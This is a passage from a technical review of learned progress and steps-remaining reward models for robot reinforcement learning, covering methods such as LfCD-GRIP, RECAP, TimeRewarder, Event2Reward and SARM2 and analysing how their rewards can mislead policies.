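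The method uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units, to decide which of the agent's states already have a reliable score. The network scores each state several times with different units switched off, and the variance of those scores measures how uncertain the prediction is. The method treats a state's score as reliable if its variance is below the largest variance among the demonstrated states. A single demonstrated state with an unusually uncertain score can therefore loosen the standard for all the others, and low variance doesn't guarantee that a score is correct.

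When two trusted states occur in the same episode, the method fills in the scores of the states between them. It converts both scores into steps remaining, divides the difference evenly over the steps the agent took, and converts the results back into scores.

Suppose the agent leaves the demonstrated route with 20 steps left and rejoins it four steps later at a state with 10 steps left. Each step of the shortcut then accounts for 2.5 demonstrated steps.

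| Steps since leaving the route | Steps left, interpolated | New target | Target in the 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the new targets, the first step of the shortcut receives a reward of 0.05, compared with 0.02 for the next step on the demonstrated route. With the old targets, it received −0.36. The interpolated values are approximate. One step into the shortcut, they place the agent 17.5 steps from the goal, when the true distance is 13. But they increase toward the goal, which matters more for a difference reward than exact distances do.

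Interpolation gives steadily rising scores to the states along any route, even a poor one. If the agent wandered for 40 steps between the same two states, each step would earn a much smaller reward, so the agent would still have a reason to prefer the quick route. But some of the states it learns to value may be useless.

The network's confidence is unreliable early in training, so the method replaces the interpolated targets with 0 with a probability that falls steadily from 1 to 0. When Li and colleagues used the interpolated targets in full from the beginning, the agent failed to learn block picking. States that don't lie between two trusted ones keep their target of 0 throughout. Once the probability reaches 0, the method no longer pushes the network's output towards 0 for successful behaviour that starts and ends at trusted states. This also removes much of the older method's halving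 problem.

### A maze, a grid and a real arm

On the grid, LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2 steps, close to the optimum of 24. Every other method averaged more than the demonstrator's 32. LfCD-GRIP's average rose to 29.5 with only three dropout passes. It rose to 33.5 with ten rounds of initial training on the demonstration instead of two, and the method no longer found the shortcut.

In a continuous maze, a demonstrator limited to a tenth of the available acceleration needed 264 steps on average. LfCD-GRIP needed about 100, and the 2021 method, which does not interpolate, needed 113. Most of the improvement over the demonstrator therefore came without interpolation, probably because the agent could follow the demonstrated corridors faster while passing through many of the same positions. Interpolation was decisive in the grid, where the agent had to pass through positions that the demonstration never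 visited.

Li and colleagues tested whether simply penalizing each step would shorten the 2021 method's episodes in the maze. With three sizes of penalty, the average episode length stayed between 111 and 119 steps. They also point out that such a penalty can reward failing quickly, as in Jena and colleagues' tasks with lava and wrong doors.

LfCD-GRIP also gave the shortest episodes when a simulated arm learned to pick up or push a block from slow demonstrations. Its lead in pushing grew as the experimenters restricted the demonstrator more severely. These comparisons used four runs per method.

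The last test used a real WidowX arm, which had to grasp a cube and lift it slightly. People gave 550 demonstrations in a simulator, using a game controller that moved the arm along one axis at a time. The policies trained in the simulator, then ran on the real arm. Behavioural cloning took 100 seconds per trial and LfCD-GRIP took 12, which is about eight times faster (the paper rounds this to ten). None of the other methods had learned the task in simulation. The test was fairly easy in other respects because the cube started in one of three fixed positions and the policy received its coordinates instead of a camera image.

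### Distance to the set of expert states

LfCD-GRIP gives useful scores to states between two trusted ones, but it gives no guidance to an agent that has left the trusted states and not returned. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, estimate how many steps such an agent is from the nearest demonstrated state and reward it for returning. They study tasks with only 2 to 25 demonstrations, supplemented by about 200 demonstrations of each of several related tasks.

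The network p outputs 0 for demonstrated states and higher values for states farther away, up to 1. (The paper calls p a proximity, although it is really a distance.) Training raises p as far as possible on the agent's own states, subject to the constraint

p(sₜ) ≤ p(sₜ₊₁) + ζ

for every step the agent has taken, where ζ is the cost of one step. A state can therefore be at most one step farther from the demonstrations than the state that followed it.

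The constraint makes the network learn the shortest recorded distance back to the demonstrated route. Suppose the agent once returned from a state in 7 steps and another time in 3. With ζ = 0.001, the setting used in the experiments, those recordings limit p to 0.007 and 0.003. Training pushes p up until it reaches the lower limit, 0.003. If the agent has never returned from a state, no recording limits p, so it can rise to 1. The network therefore tends to overestimate distances for states with little data, which protects against the falsely high scores that mislead agents in states outside the data.

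In practice, training enforces the constraint through a penalty 100 times as strong as the term that pushes the distance estimate up, so a lucky step that happens in fewer than about one in a hundred attempts from a state has little influence on the estimate. This makes the estimated distance slightly less optimistic than a true shortest path.

The complete reward is

R = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)].

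Here d is the score from a discriminator that classifies actions by whether an expert would take them in the demonstrated task. The discriminator also learns from the related tasks, and states that score high enough join the set of expert states. With λ = 100, the reward is 0.1 for each step back towards that set and −0.1 for each step away.

The distance alone does not reward progress along the demonstrated route, because p is zero everywhere on it. The agent would earn as much by returning to the start of a demonstration as to its end. The discriminator has to provide the incentive to move towards the end, and in the experiments the two parts together worked better than either alone. However, the discriminator's score is never negative, so in a task where success ends the episode, it would bring back the incentive to delay finishing.

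The method averaged 81.2% success on nine tasks, with five runs per task. The best alternative on each task averaged 24.7 percentage points lower. With two demonstrations in a maze, Lee and colleagues' goal-proximity method reached 96%, compared with 94% for the new method, but it averaged 19% over all nine tasks. The maze and its goal were fixed, whereas most of the manipulation tasks varied the positions of objects, the table and the arm.

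This comparison favours the new method because the 2021 one received no demonstrations of the related tasks, which Liu and Zhang found no straightforward way to label with proximity to the target task's goal. GAIL did receive them but averaged only 36%. When trained without the related tasks, the new method did about as well in most tasks as with the distance reward alone, which suggests that much of its lead comes from the additional data.

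More demonstrations also reduced the advantage. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, the method averaged 85% on five tasks, compared with 70% for three standard methods. Adding the distance reward to GAIL improved its results on three of five tasks, but in the manipulation tasks this took 200 demonstrations. Both networks learn alongside the policy, so another policy can't use the finished reward to learn the task from scratch.

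## Predicting the steps left to success on real robots: Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models, 2025

Lee and colleagues had to keep updating their proximity network during practice, because a network trained only on demonstrations failed to guide the agent. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues train their reward network on demonstrations and then freeze it. They start from a large model already trained on images and text from the web, and rely on it to make sensible predictions in situations the demonstrations don't cover. They finished the project at Google DeepMind in April 2024.

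### From imitation to practice

The model is PaLI, which has 3 billion parameters, takes images and text as input, and outputs text. Ghasemipour and colleagues write each robot action as a short string of tokens, the units of text the model outputs, so the same model can control a robot. When trained only by imitation, this design is equivalent to RT-2, the earlier robot model used as the baseline.

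In stage 1, the model learns from demonstrations. Each training example contains an observation oₜ, the demonstrator's action aₜ and a goal g that the robot reached at a later step t′. Training minimises two losses:

−log p(aₜ | oₜ, g) and −log p(t′ − t | oₜ, g).

The loss on actions teaches the model to imitate, and the loss on step counts teaches it to predict a probability distribution over the number of steps left. For LanguageTable, a robot arm that pushes blocks around a table, the model assigns probabilities to 50 bins covering 0 to 100 steps. For Aloha, a two-armed robot, it assigns a probability to each number of steps up to 300. Each Aloha step is a group of five actions lasting half a second.

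In stage 2, the robot practises. A frozen copy of the model computes the average prediction,

d(o, g) = Σ n × p(n | o, g),

where the sum runs over all step counts n. The reward is the fall in this average:

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g).

If the prediction falls from 20 steps to 18, the robot receives a reward of 2. If the robot knocks the block away and the prediction rises from 20 to 35, the reward is -15.

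An attempt ends in success when the same prediction gives d(o, g) ≤ s, where s is a very small number of steps. Without this rule, much of the recorded data would show the robot resting at the goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues found the threshold significantly more reliable than training the model to classify success directly, though they give no figures. They use it where no true success signal is available, as on the real robots.

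Attempts also end at a time limit or when a person stops them. The method then computes the discounted return from each recorded step, with γ = 0.9. It applies REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. After collecting about 1,000 steps and making 16 updates, the method discards the data and starts again.

### Why practice can outperform the demonstrator

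Suppose d is exactly the average number of steps the demonstrator would need to finish the task. The demonstrator's behaviour then reduces d by 1 per step on average, so an action that reduces it by more than 1 is better than the demonstrator's usual choice. If every action the robot takes reduces d by at least 1 on average, the average number of steps it needs to finish is at most the starting value of d, because d can't fall below zero.

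In a small navigation test, the demonstrator visited five waypoints before heading for the goal, and a policy trained by imitation made similar detours. With practice, the policy quickly learned nearly optimal paths without access to the true reward.

This argument looks only one step ahead. For longer stretches, the identity for discounted differences gives a return of

R = d(oₜ) − (1 − γ)[d(oₜ₊₁) + γd(oₜ₊₂) + γ²d(oₜ₊₃) + …],

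where the last prediction repeats forever once the attempt ends. (Ghasemipour and colleagues stop the sum when the attempt ends, which is correct only if the final prediction is zero.) The robot can't change d(oₜ), so it does best to keep a weighted average of its future predictions low. With γ = 0.9, about 65% of the weight falls on the next ten steps. Apart from a constant factor, this is the accumulated distance that Dynamical Distance Learning minimises.

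Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that this term keeps the robot in places where the demonstrator was competent. Suppose a robot is 20 predicted steps from the goal and can take either of two routes. On the familiar route, the prediction falls by 1 at each step, and the return is 8.8. The other route takes only 6 steps but passes through positions where the demonstrator was clumsy, so the prediction jumps to 40 and stays there until the robot arrives. The return is then only 3.6, so the robot favours the familiar route even though it takes more than three times as long. The term therefore partly protects against unfamiliar behaviour, but it can also discourage a faster technique that the demonstrator never mastered.

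Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robo-Dopamine* that similar rewards can create a "semantic trap", in which the agent prefers high scores at intermediate steps to finishing the task. The lingering term looks like a reward for staying near the goal when the score is positive progress, and like a penalty for staying far away when the score is minus the distance. These descriptions are equivalent because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged.

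As in the corridor example, the lingering term matters only when finishing is risky. It can then keep a robot waiting even if a failed attempt wouldn't end the episode. Suppose a robot is 2 predicted steps from inserting a peg. Holding still earns 0 and a successful push earns 2. If the push fails, the robot drops the peg and the prediction jumps to 40, giving a reward of -38. Recovering at the demonstrator's pace earns back only about 9 after discounting, so pushing is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 94% of the time. Without discounting, the robot would earn back all 40 and should always push.

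### Outside the demonstrated states

The argument for staying near competent behaviour requires accurate predictions, but the demonstrations provide no check on predictions for states they don't cover. As with goal proximity, the robot can earn a large reward by moving to an unfamiliar state where the network predicts too few steps to success. The lingering term then rewards it for staying there. If the prediction drops below the success threshold, the attempt ends and is wrongly counted as a success.

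Unrecoverable states are also a problem. The proof that practice improves on the demonstrator requires a prediction of infinitely many steps from these states, but the LanguageTable model can't predict more than 100. The Aloha data contain only successful attempts. As with the step-count classifiers that Akella studied, the predicted probabilities add up to 1 over finite arrival times, leaving none for never reaching the goal.

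Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that failures not covered by the data are a key challenge, especially when no demonstration shows how to recover. They suggest training the predictor on recordings of robots as well as demonstrations. Tan and colleagues instead estimate progress both forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, and trust the result less when the two estimates disagree.

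### A slip that splits the prediction

The average number of steps left can be the same for a predictable state and a risky one. If the robot needs 4 steps half the time and 60 steps otherwise, the average is 32, the same as if it always needed 32. The full distribution has two separate peaks in the first case and one in the second.

Ghasemipour and colleagues show this on the Aloha task, in which the left arm holds a socket and the right arm inserts a peg. When the peg is nearly in, almost all the probability is on a small number of steps remaining. In the next frame, the gripper lets go too early and the peg is about to fall. The prediction widens and splits into several peaks, ranging from a quick recovery to a long one. As the robot recovers over the following frames, the peaks merge into one near zero.

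In another recording, the socket starts to slip from the left gripper. The slip is barely visible from the left wrist camera and invisible from the other three, yet the predicted distribution over steps left spreads out immediately. The model still gives some probability to an immediate save until the socket falls.

The reward uses only the average, so the gamble and the steady approach are scored the same. Ghasemipour and colleagues leave it to future work to give bad outcomes more weight. The average still changes as soon as the slip happens, and it can register progress that a simpler reward would penalise. In one attempt, the robot picks up the peg at an angle that makes insertion impossible, and the predicted number of steps stays high. The prediction falls when the robot drops the peg, because the robot can now grasp it properly.

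### Practice compared with more demonstrations

The simulated LanguageTable experiments used 10%, 20% or 80% of 181,020 human demonstrations, with three practice runs for each amount. The robot practised pushing one named block to another. The table gives success rates, including two tests of transfer to new settings. The comparisons with extra demonstrations come from the project page for *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025).

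| Setting | Before practice | After practice | Amount of practice | With more demonstrations instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks | 45% | 75% | 10% more episodes | 60% with 8 times as many |
| Real blocks | 63% | 87.5% | 15% more episodes | 62% with 4 times as many |
| Trained on real blocks, practised in simulation | 22% | 59% | 3% more episodes | Not tested |
| Trained on real blocks, practised with a banana | 63% | 85% | 8 hours on two robots | Not tested |

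On the real robots, practice improved performance even though extra demonstrations had stopped helping. One person could supervise three or four robots, and only had to reset a table when a block fell off or nobody had shuffled the blocks for several minutes. Each experiment took about 20 hours. There were only three runs, one starting from 80% of the demonstrations and two from 20%, but all three improved by a similar amount.

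Aloha was a harder test, with 70 numbers to choose at every step. A small policy trained on 800 human demonstrations generated the larger sets of episodes used for stage 1. A model that imitated 5,000 of these episodes and then practised for another 2,500 did better than one that imitated 10,000, and about as well as one that imitated 15,000. This result depends partly on information from the simulator, which the experimenters used to add a small reward when the peg reached the end of the socket, because the cameras could not show this. The added reward also makes a risky final push more attractive.

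### The contribution of web pretraining

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how much pretraining helps by comparing three versions of the reward model. One started from the normal PaLI, one from vision and language parts that had been trained separately but not together, and one from random weights. The policy always started from the normal PaLI, because the other versions imitated the demonstrations too poorly. The comparison therefore measures only how pretraining affects the reward.

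The normal version gave the best results at every amount of data. Results with the randomly initialised reward model varied widely, and practice brought no meaningful improvement with 10% or 20% of the demonstrations. The fully pretrained reward model produced better policies from 20% of the data than the separately trained one did from 80%. These results support freezing the network, at least for robots that start with a reasonable policy and practise briefly.

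The banana experiment tested generalisation further. The demonstrations contained no bananas, and a banana pushed in the wrong place spins instead of moving forward. During practice, the robot learned to push the banana at its middle or tips. The robot's 63% starting success rate came from a policy that had already practised with blocks, so the experiment doesn't show what imitation alone would have achieved.

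### What happens when practice continues too long

Success rates can decline if practice continues after they peak. Ghasemipour and colleagues stopped the simulated runs when success appeared to level off, and they call for better stopping rules or stronger constraints on the policy. They don't know the cause, but the policy may gradually reach states where the frozen predictions are wrong and learn to exploit the errors. The lingering term pulls the policy towards competent behaviour but does not reliably prevent the decline.

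The predicted steps are also a poor guide to when to stop training, since they might keep improving while the true success rate falls. Someone has to measure success independently, which adds back some of the human work the method was designed to reduce.

The method also has practical limits. It discards its practice data after each round, and longer tasks would need someone to mark where each subtask starts and ends. The experimenters built a real version of the peg task but did not finish the practice stage before the project ended.

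### Judging actions instead of paying for them: π*0.6

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) also predict the steps left to success, but they use the prediction to label recorded actions as good or bad. Their method, RECAP, improves a robot model made by the company Physical Intelligence.

People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step before the end, then 0 for success or a large penalty for failure. A separate network, the value function, predicts the total reward still to come as a distribution over 201 bins. This total is minus the number of steps left in a successful attempt, and far lower in a failed one. Unlike Ghasemipour and colleagues' predictor, this network learns from failures, so a position that often leads to failure gets a low value even if successful attempts from it are quick.

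RECAP judges an action by its advantage, which measures how much better things went than the value function predicted. Away from the end of an attempt, the advantage over 50 steps, or one second, is

A = (fall in predicted steps) − 50.

If the prediction falls from 3,000 steps to 2,930, the advantage is 20. If it falls only to 2,970, the advantage is −20. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* also scores recorded actions as progress minus time spent. Subtracting 1 from Ghasemipour and colleagues' reward gives the one-step version of this advantage.

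The methods use the number differently. RECAP labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the experimenters usually set so that about 40% of the robot's recorded behaviour qualifies. Corrections by a human operator are labelled positive regardless of their advantage. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with the label as an additional text input. During use, the policy always receives the positive label.

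A wrong prediction therefore does less immediate harm. It can mislabel a recorded action, but the policy does not search for new states with falsely good predictions. After each round, Amin and colleagues also retrain the value function on the new attempts and their human labels, which can correct an error the robot has started to exploit. However, people must judge every attempt, whereas Ghasemipour and colleagues' robots detect success automatically.

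Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) illustrates why judging single actions is useful. A robot making espresso may struggle to insert the coffee holder because it grasped the holder at the wrong angle much earlier. A good value function's estimate drops at the bad grasp, so the method can attribute the later difficulty to that grasp.

RECAP more than doubled successes per hour when robots made espresso or folded varied laundry, compared with the same model before it learned from practice and corrections. It also roughly halved the failure rate on these tasks. When robots folded T-shirts and shorts, successes per hour rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections. In a stricter test that required the shirt's collar to face up, two rounds of 600 attempts brought the success rate to 97%.

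Amin and colleagues also trained the policy with PPO on the same recordings, and it performed far worse than RECAP. PPO works best with fresh data and here had to learn from a fixed set, so this result doesn't show that steps left make a poor reward. In the 2026 version of the paper, Amin and colleagues trained without the robot's own attempts, using only demonstrations and corrections. This gave worse results on the laundry task, so the robot's labelled attempts contributed to the improvement.

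Scoring recorded actions has a different weakness, because the value function is usually trained on the same attempts it is later used to score. If it memorises how many steps were left in every frame, its prediction falls by exactly 50 over each 50-step stretch, so every advantage is zero. In a robotic chess experiment, *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports that a value function with 3 billion parameters memorised its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones. The experimenters replaced it with a smaller network, trained for less time.

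*SimPT* (2026) addresses the problem by dividing the attempts into five groups and judging each group with a value function trained on the other four. With this change, RECAP succeeded in 79.4% of 1,400 held-out simulated trials, compared with 76.5% of 1,400 for the standard version.

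## Learning progress from video, and what to do when work is undone: TimeRewarder and its successors, 2025 to 2026

Robot recordings are expensive to collect, but videos of people handling objects are plentiful. These videos contain no robot actions, but a network can still learn from them how much time passes between two frames. In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) used about 220,000 short clips of people moving everyday objects. In one version of their method, a network predicted the number of steps from one frame to a later one. The reward for a simulated robot arm was the negative of the predicted distance to a goal image, scaled down, plus 1 for success. On five tasks, the method sped up learning by up to 18 times compared with the success reward alone.

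Alakuijala and colleagues also tried a difference reward, which worked less well, possibly because it was noisier. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the difference reward directly.

### Predicting the time between two frames

The network F sees two frames of an expert video and predicts the time between them as a signed fraction of the video's length. For frames u and v of a video with T frames, the target is

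(v − u) / (T − 1).

In a 101-frame video, the target for frames 20 and 50 is 0.3. For the same frames in reverse order it is −0.3. During reinforcement learning the network stays fixed and the agent receives

r = F(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) + α × success,

where oₜ and oₜ₊₁ are consecutive camera images and success is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues set α to ten times the largest predicted distance in the agent's first 100 attempts, though the results hardly depended on this choice. With perfect predictions, the expert would earn 0.01 per step in the 101-frame video and 1 in total, before the success reward. A slower expert would also earn 1, because the targets are fractions of the video.

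The reward uses only pairs of consecutive frames, which make up just 2% of all pairs in a 101-frame video. Training therefore samples a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ. This raises the share of consecutive pairs to 19%, and more than half of the sampled pairs are at most 10 frames apart.

Expert videos show only forward progress, so a network trained only on frame pairs in their original order would have no examples of lost progress. Reversed pairs provide those examples. When Liu and colleagues removed the reversed pairs, success dropped sharply on pushing a kettle with a stick and putting a ball in a basket, two tasks where failed grasps are common.

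The network outputs probabilities for 20 bins between −1 and 1 instead of a single number. Training splits each target between the two nearest bins. If their centres are −0.05 and 0.05, a target of 0.01 becomes 40% for the lower bin and 60% for the upper one, since 0.4 × (−0.05) + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.01. The reward is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Ordinary regression did much worse in tasks where a brief decisive action, such as lifting the ball, follows a long preparation.

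The paper relates this reward to potential-based shaping, but the policy-invariance theorem doesn't cover it. The network compares two frames directly, so its outputs need not be differences in a single per-frame score. If it outputs 0.02 for a move from A to B and −0.01 for the move back, the agent earns 0.01 for every round trip.

### Ten tasks with a simulated arm

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 100 expert videos and eight runs per task. After 200,000 steps, the agent succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten. On nine tasks, it also learned faster and finished with a higher success rate than agents trained with other video-based rewards.

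On nine tasks, TimeRewarder also outperformed Meta-World's hand-designed dense reward, which researchers usually treat as an upper bound. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hand-designed reward gives too little guidance before the arm touches the object.

The experiments use more varied starting positions than Meta-World normally does. This makes the test more realistic, but it also disadvantages competing methods that match the agent's images to an expert's, because those methods rely on the agent and the expert starting from similar positions.

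In one failed attempt to open a window, the arm made the opening motion in mid-air without touching the handle. Two of the other methods rewarded this motion. TimeRewarder's score rose only when the arm moved the handle.

Human videos helped when robot videos were scarce. In three tasks, agents usually failed when the network learned from a single robot video or from 20 human videos alone. Combining the two raised success substantially. Adding the human videos to 100 robot videos made little difference.

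### Later does not always mean closer

These methods assume that a later frame of a successful video is closer to the end of the task. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* points out that real progress is uneven, with long plateaus during waiting or careful alignment and sudden jumps when the robot completes a subgoal. If a demonstrator pauses for 20 of 100 frames, the time labels count the pause as a fifth of the task. They also count detours as progress.

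Repeated motions cause a different error. Liu and colleagues describe a six-frame video in which a hand looks the same when it reaches for a drawer and when it withdraws after putting an object inside. The reaching frame is 4 steps from the end and the withdrawing frame is 1 step from it. A network that takes single frames as input can only learn the average, 2.5, for both.

The frame right after the hand first reaches out is 3 steps from the end, so the estimate rises from 2.5 to 3 and a difference reward penalises a correct move. Giving the network a few earlier frames would let it distinguish the two situations. But a short history isn't always enough, because a robot moving several identical objects may need to remember how many it has already moved.

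The most serious errors occur when the agent undoes its own work. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and the demonstration takes five steps. In the robot's attempt, the cup slips out of the gripper at step 4, but the arm continues to the shelf. In the table, the robot's reward at each step is the change in score.

| Step | What happens | Elapsed-time score | Reward | Score that registers the loss | Reward |
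|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gripper reaches the cup | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | It grasps the cup | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | It lifts the cup | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | The cup falls to the table | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 5 | The empty gripper reaches the shelf | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| | Total | | 1.0 | | 0 |

The elapsed-time model gives the failed attempt as much reward as a perfect one, and rewards the slip as much as the grasp. A video-based network isn't given the elapsed time, but it can make the same mistake because an arm moving towards the shelf looks like the end of a demonstration. Reversed videos help only partly, because a lift played backwards shows a gripper lowering a cup and doesn't show what it looks like when a cup falls from a raised gripper.

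*Grana* (2026) scores recorded stretches of actions by adding up the discounted changes in predicted progress, so a decrease lowers the score. With γ = 0.99, lifting and then dropping the cup scores 0.2 − 0.99 × 0.4 = −0.196 if predicted progress falls when the cup drops. Under the elapsed-time model, the same two steps score 0.398.

If the robot picks the cup up again, the second model rewards the regained progress, and this reward cancels the earlier penalty. The robot could exploit a model that missed the fall but rewarded the new grasp and lift, gaining 0.4 each time it dropped the cup and picked it up again.

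### Simulated drops and collisions

One remedy is to include failures in the reward model's training data. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) generates them automatically in a simulator. A motion planner moves an arm through five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place), and the program disrupts a chosen phase. It shifts the grasp target so that the gripper misses the object, turns off collision avoidance, or adds random rotations during transport so that the object falls. In recovery episodes, the arm collides with something and then follows a new plan to complete the task.

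The simulator also supplies the labels. In a successful episode, the score rises steadily. If the object falls, the score peaks at the moment of the fall and then decreases. In a recovery, it drops at the collision and then rises again. Automatic checks discard episodes in which the disruption did not have the intended effect, for example when a shifted grasp still held the object.

The full dataset has 26,579 episodes, including some from real robots, but only 255 are labelled as recoveries. Fang and colleagues used it to train a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that takes the instruction, the current image and two earlier images as input. On held-out episodes, its scores were off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.131 for a version trained without failures. The best existing reward model had an error of 0.230, but that comparison is less informative because the other models had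 not learned this way of scoring. On data from DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings, the new model's error was 0.259.

How the score is converted into a reward affects the risk of lingering. In simulation, the robot receives an absolute reward, scaled to total at most 1 over a full-length episode, plus 1 for completing the task. Suppose the robot is halfway through an episode, holding an object just short of its target, with a score of 0.9. Waiting until time runs out earns another 0.45. If a failed attempt to finish would forfeit all further reward, then, ignoring discounting, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 45%. In these tests, adding the score worked as well as or better than using the success reward alone.

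On a real arm, the reward at each decision until success was the score minus 1. Waiting at a score of 0.9 therefore gives a reward of −0.1 per decision, so finishing increases the total reward. Adding the score to the usual step penalty raised success from 60% to 80% on stacking cups and from 40% to 70% on putting a ball in a basket. Each policy had 10 trials, so these gains are two and three extra successes.

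### Labelling setbacks without giving them a number

A robot that drops a cup has clearly made less progress than just before, even if it is hard to say how much of the task remains. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) train on such comparisons in *Event2Reward*. They collected about 100,000 records of real robots and kept 72,592 attempts, most of them failures. For each attempt, an AI model and a person independently marked when progress stalled, when the robot lost something it had achieved, and when it recovered. Other people reviewed the disagreements. The model and the person agreed on the main type of event in 88% of one set of 8,146 attempts.

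Ordinary successful attempts still get time labels, which set the scale of the scores. For a drop followed by a recovery, the extra loss is

[max(0, p − min(pₐ, pᵣ) + m)]²,

where p is the score after the drop, pₐ is the score before it, pᵣ is the score after the recovery and m is a safety margin. Suppose pₐ = 0.60, pᵣ = 0.55 and m = 0.1. If the network gives the dropped cup 0.70, the loss is (0.70 − 0.55 + 0.1)² = 0.0625. The loss disappears once the score falls to 0.45 or below.

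Nie and colleagues use potential-based shaping to turn the scores into a reward, and set the score to zero in terminal states. Even when the policy-invariance theorem applies, a wrong score can slow learning by rewarding the action that caused a loss.

The results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, show this drawback. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs for each of four groups of ten tasks. Robo-Dopamine combines forward and backward progress estimates, and Robometer is trained on time labels and on comparisons between whole attempts.

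| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

On the Goal tasks, both older models did worse than using no progress reward. Event2Reward outperformed the success reward by about 18 percentage points on average.

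After 30 minutes of training on real robots, its success rate averaged 60% on three insertion tasks, compared with 38% for Robometer and 23% for the success reward alone. On three easier tasks, the rates were 90%, 82% and 67%. Both learned models were adapted to each task with five successful and five flawed attempts. Marking the setbacks took about a minute per task.

Training on the collection of real attempts helped only slightly, despite the collection's size. Without that stage, but with the same adaptation to the target tasks, success on the Object tasks fell from 72.2% to 70.1%.

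### Recognising stages and practising repeatedly

*SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to identify which part of a task the robot is doing. The classifier takes several seconds of video and labels it as one of 21 basic actions, such as pulling or pouring, or as none of them. A second network uses this label to select which of its specialised parts to use, and estimates the fraction of the attempt still to come. This fraction is expressed as a negative number, so the target thirty seconds into a two-minute attempt is −0.75.

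This target still depends on time. To keep the network from simply counting frames, training adds as many as three frames from a rewound part of the video. People also label about 100 attempts by the robot's weakest policy, so that the network learns from mistakes that don't appear in the demonstrations.

The robot then improves in rounds. It collects new attempts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains a small network that corrects the original policy's actions. The training also uses a reward for the outcome of each attempt. No one has to label progress in the new attempts, though a person still resets the objects.

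Chen and colleagues tested this on cleaning a whiteboard and on folding shorts that started either flat or crumpled. The last three rows of the table start from the policy in the second row and add three rounds of practice.

| Training | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1/12 | 0/12 | 4/20 |
| Reinforcement learning on demonstrations, SARM2 reward | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
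| Practice, success reward only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| Practice, fine-tuned Robometer | 10/12 | 5/12 | 13/20 |
| Practice, SARM2 | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

After practice with only a success reward, the robot's successes at folding crumpled shorts fell from four to two. Chen and colleagues explain that a single reward at the end cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones during about three minutes of flattening. The decline could also be chance, but SARM2 led in all three columns. SARM2's corrections apply to individual movements and can't repair a wrong plan for the whole task.

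### Lowering scores on the agent's own states

Lee and colleagues countered falsely high scores by training their proximity network to output 0 on the agent's own states. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lowers the scores more gently. Its network takes the first frame, the current frame and the goal, and predicts what fraction of the task is complete. On the agent's own frames, the training target is 0.9 times the current prediction, so a score of 0.80 gets a target of 0.72. Continued training on expert videos raises the scores of frames that look like the expert's.

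This "push-back" helped considerably when a simulated arm had to open a door or use a hammer. The agent mastered an easy reaching task in the first tenth of training, but its performance later declined. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the method had started to penalise good behaviour. The 2021 method has the same weakness.

In *ProgAgent*, Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026) apply push-back to an agent that learns several tasks in sequence. They train the network towards predicting zero with high uncertainty on the agent's own frames. They report that removing this step substantially lowered success on the last task. Push-back can make the reward more conservative in unfamiliar states, but because it lowers the scores of both a dropped cup and a lifted one, it doesn't teach the network that the dropped cup is worse.

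The agent's reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the predicted progress. The paper says this guarantees policy invariance, but the shaping term replaces the task reward, so there is no original best policy to preserve. As in the corridor example, the agent has a reason to finish only if Φ isn't set to zero at the final state.

ProgAgent had the highest success rate on all three tasks, at 98.8%, 73.5% and 72.6%. The best competitor on each task reached 98.5%, 72.8% and 72.4%, gaps smaller than the variation between runs. Its lead over Rank2Reward, which learns to put video frames in order, was much larger, at 11 to 56 percentage points. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because ProgAgent also has mechanisms that keep it from forgetting earlier tasks.

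### Accurate progress and useful rewards

A common test of progress models is value-order correlation, which *TOPReward* (2026) defines as the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the order of the frames. A value of 1 means the scores rise throughout the video, so a model that only counts frames gets a 1 on a successful video.

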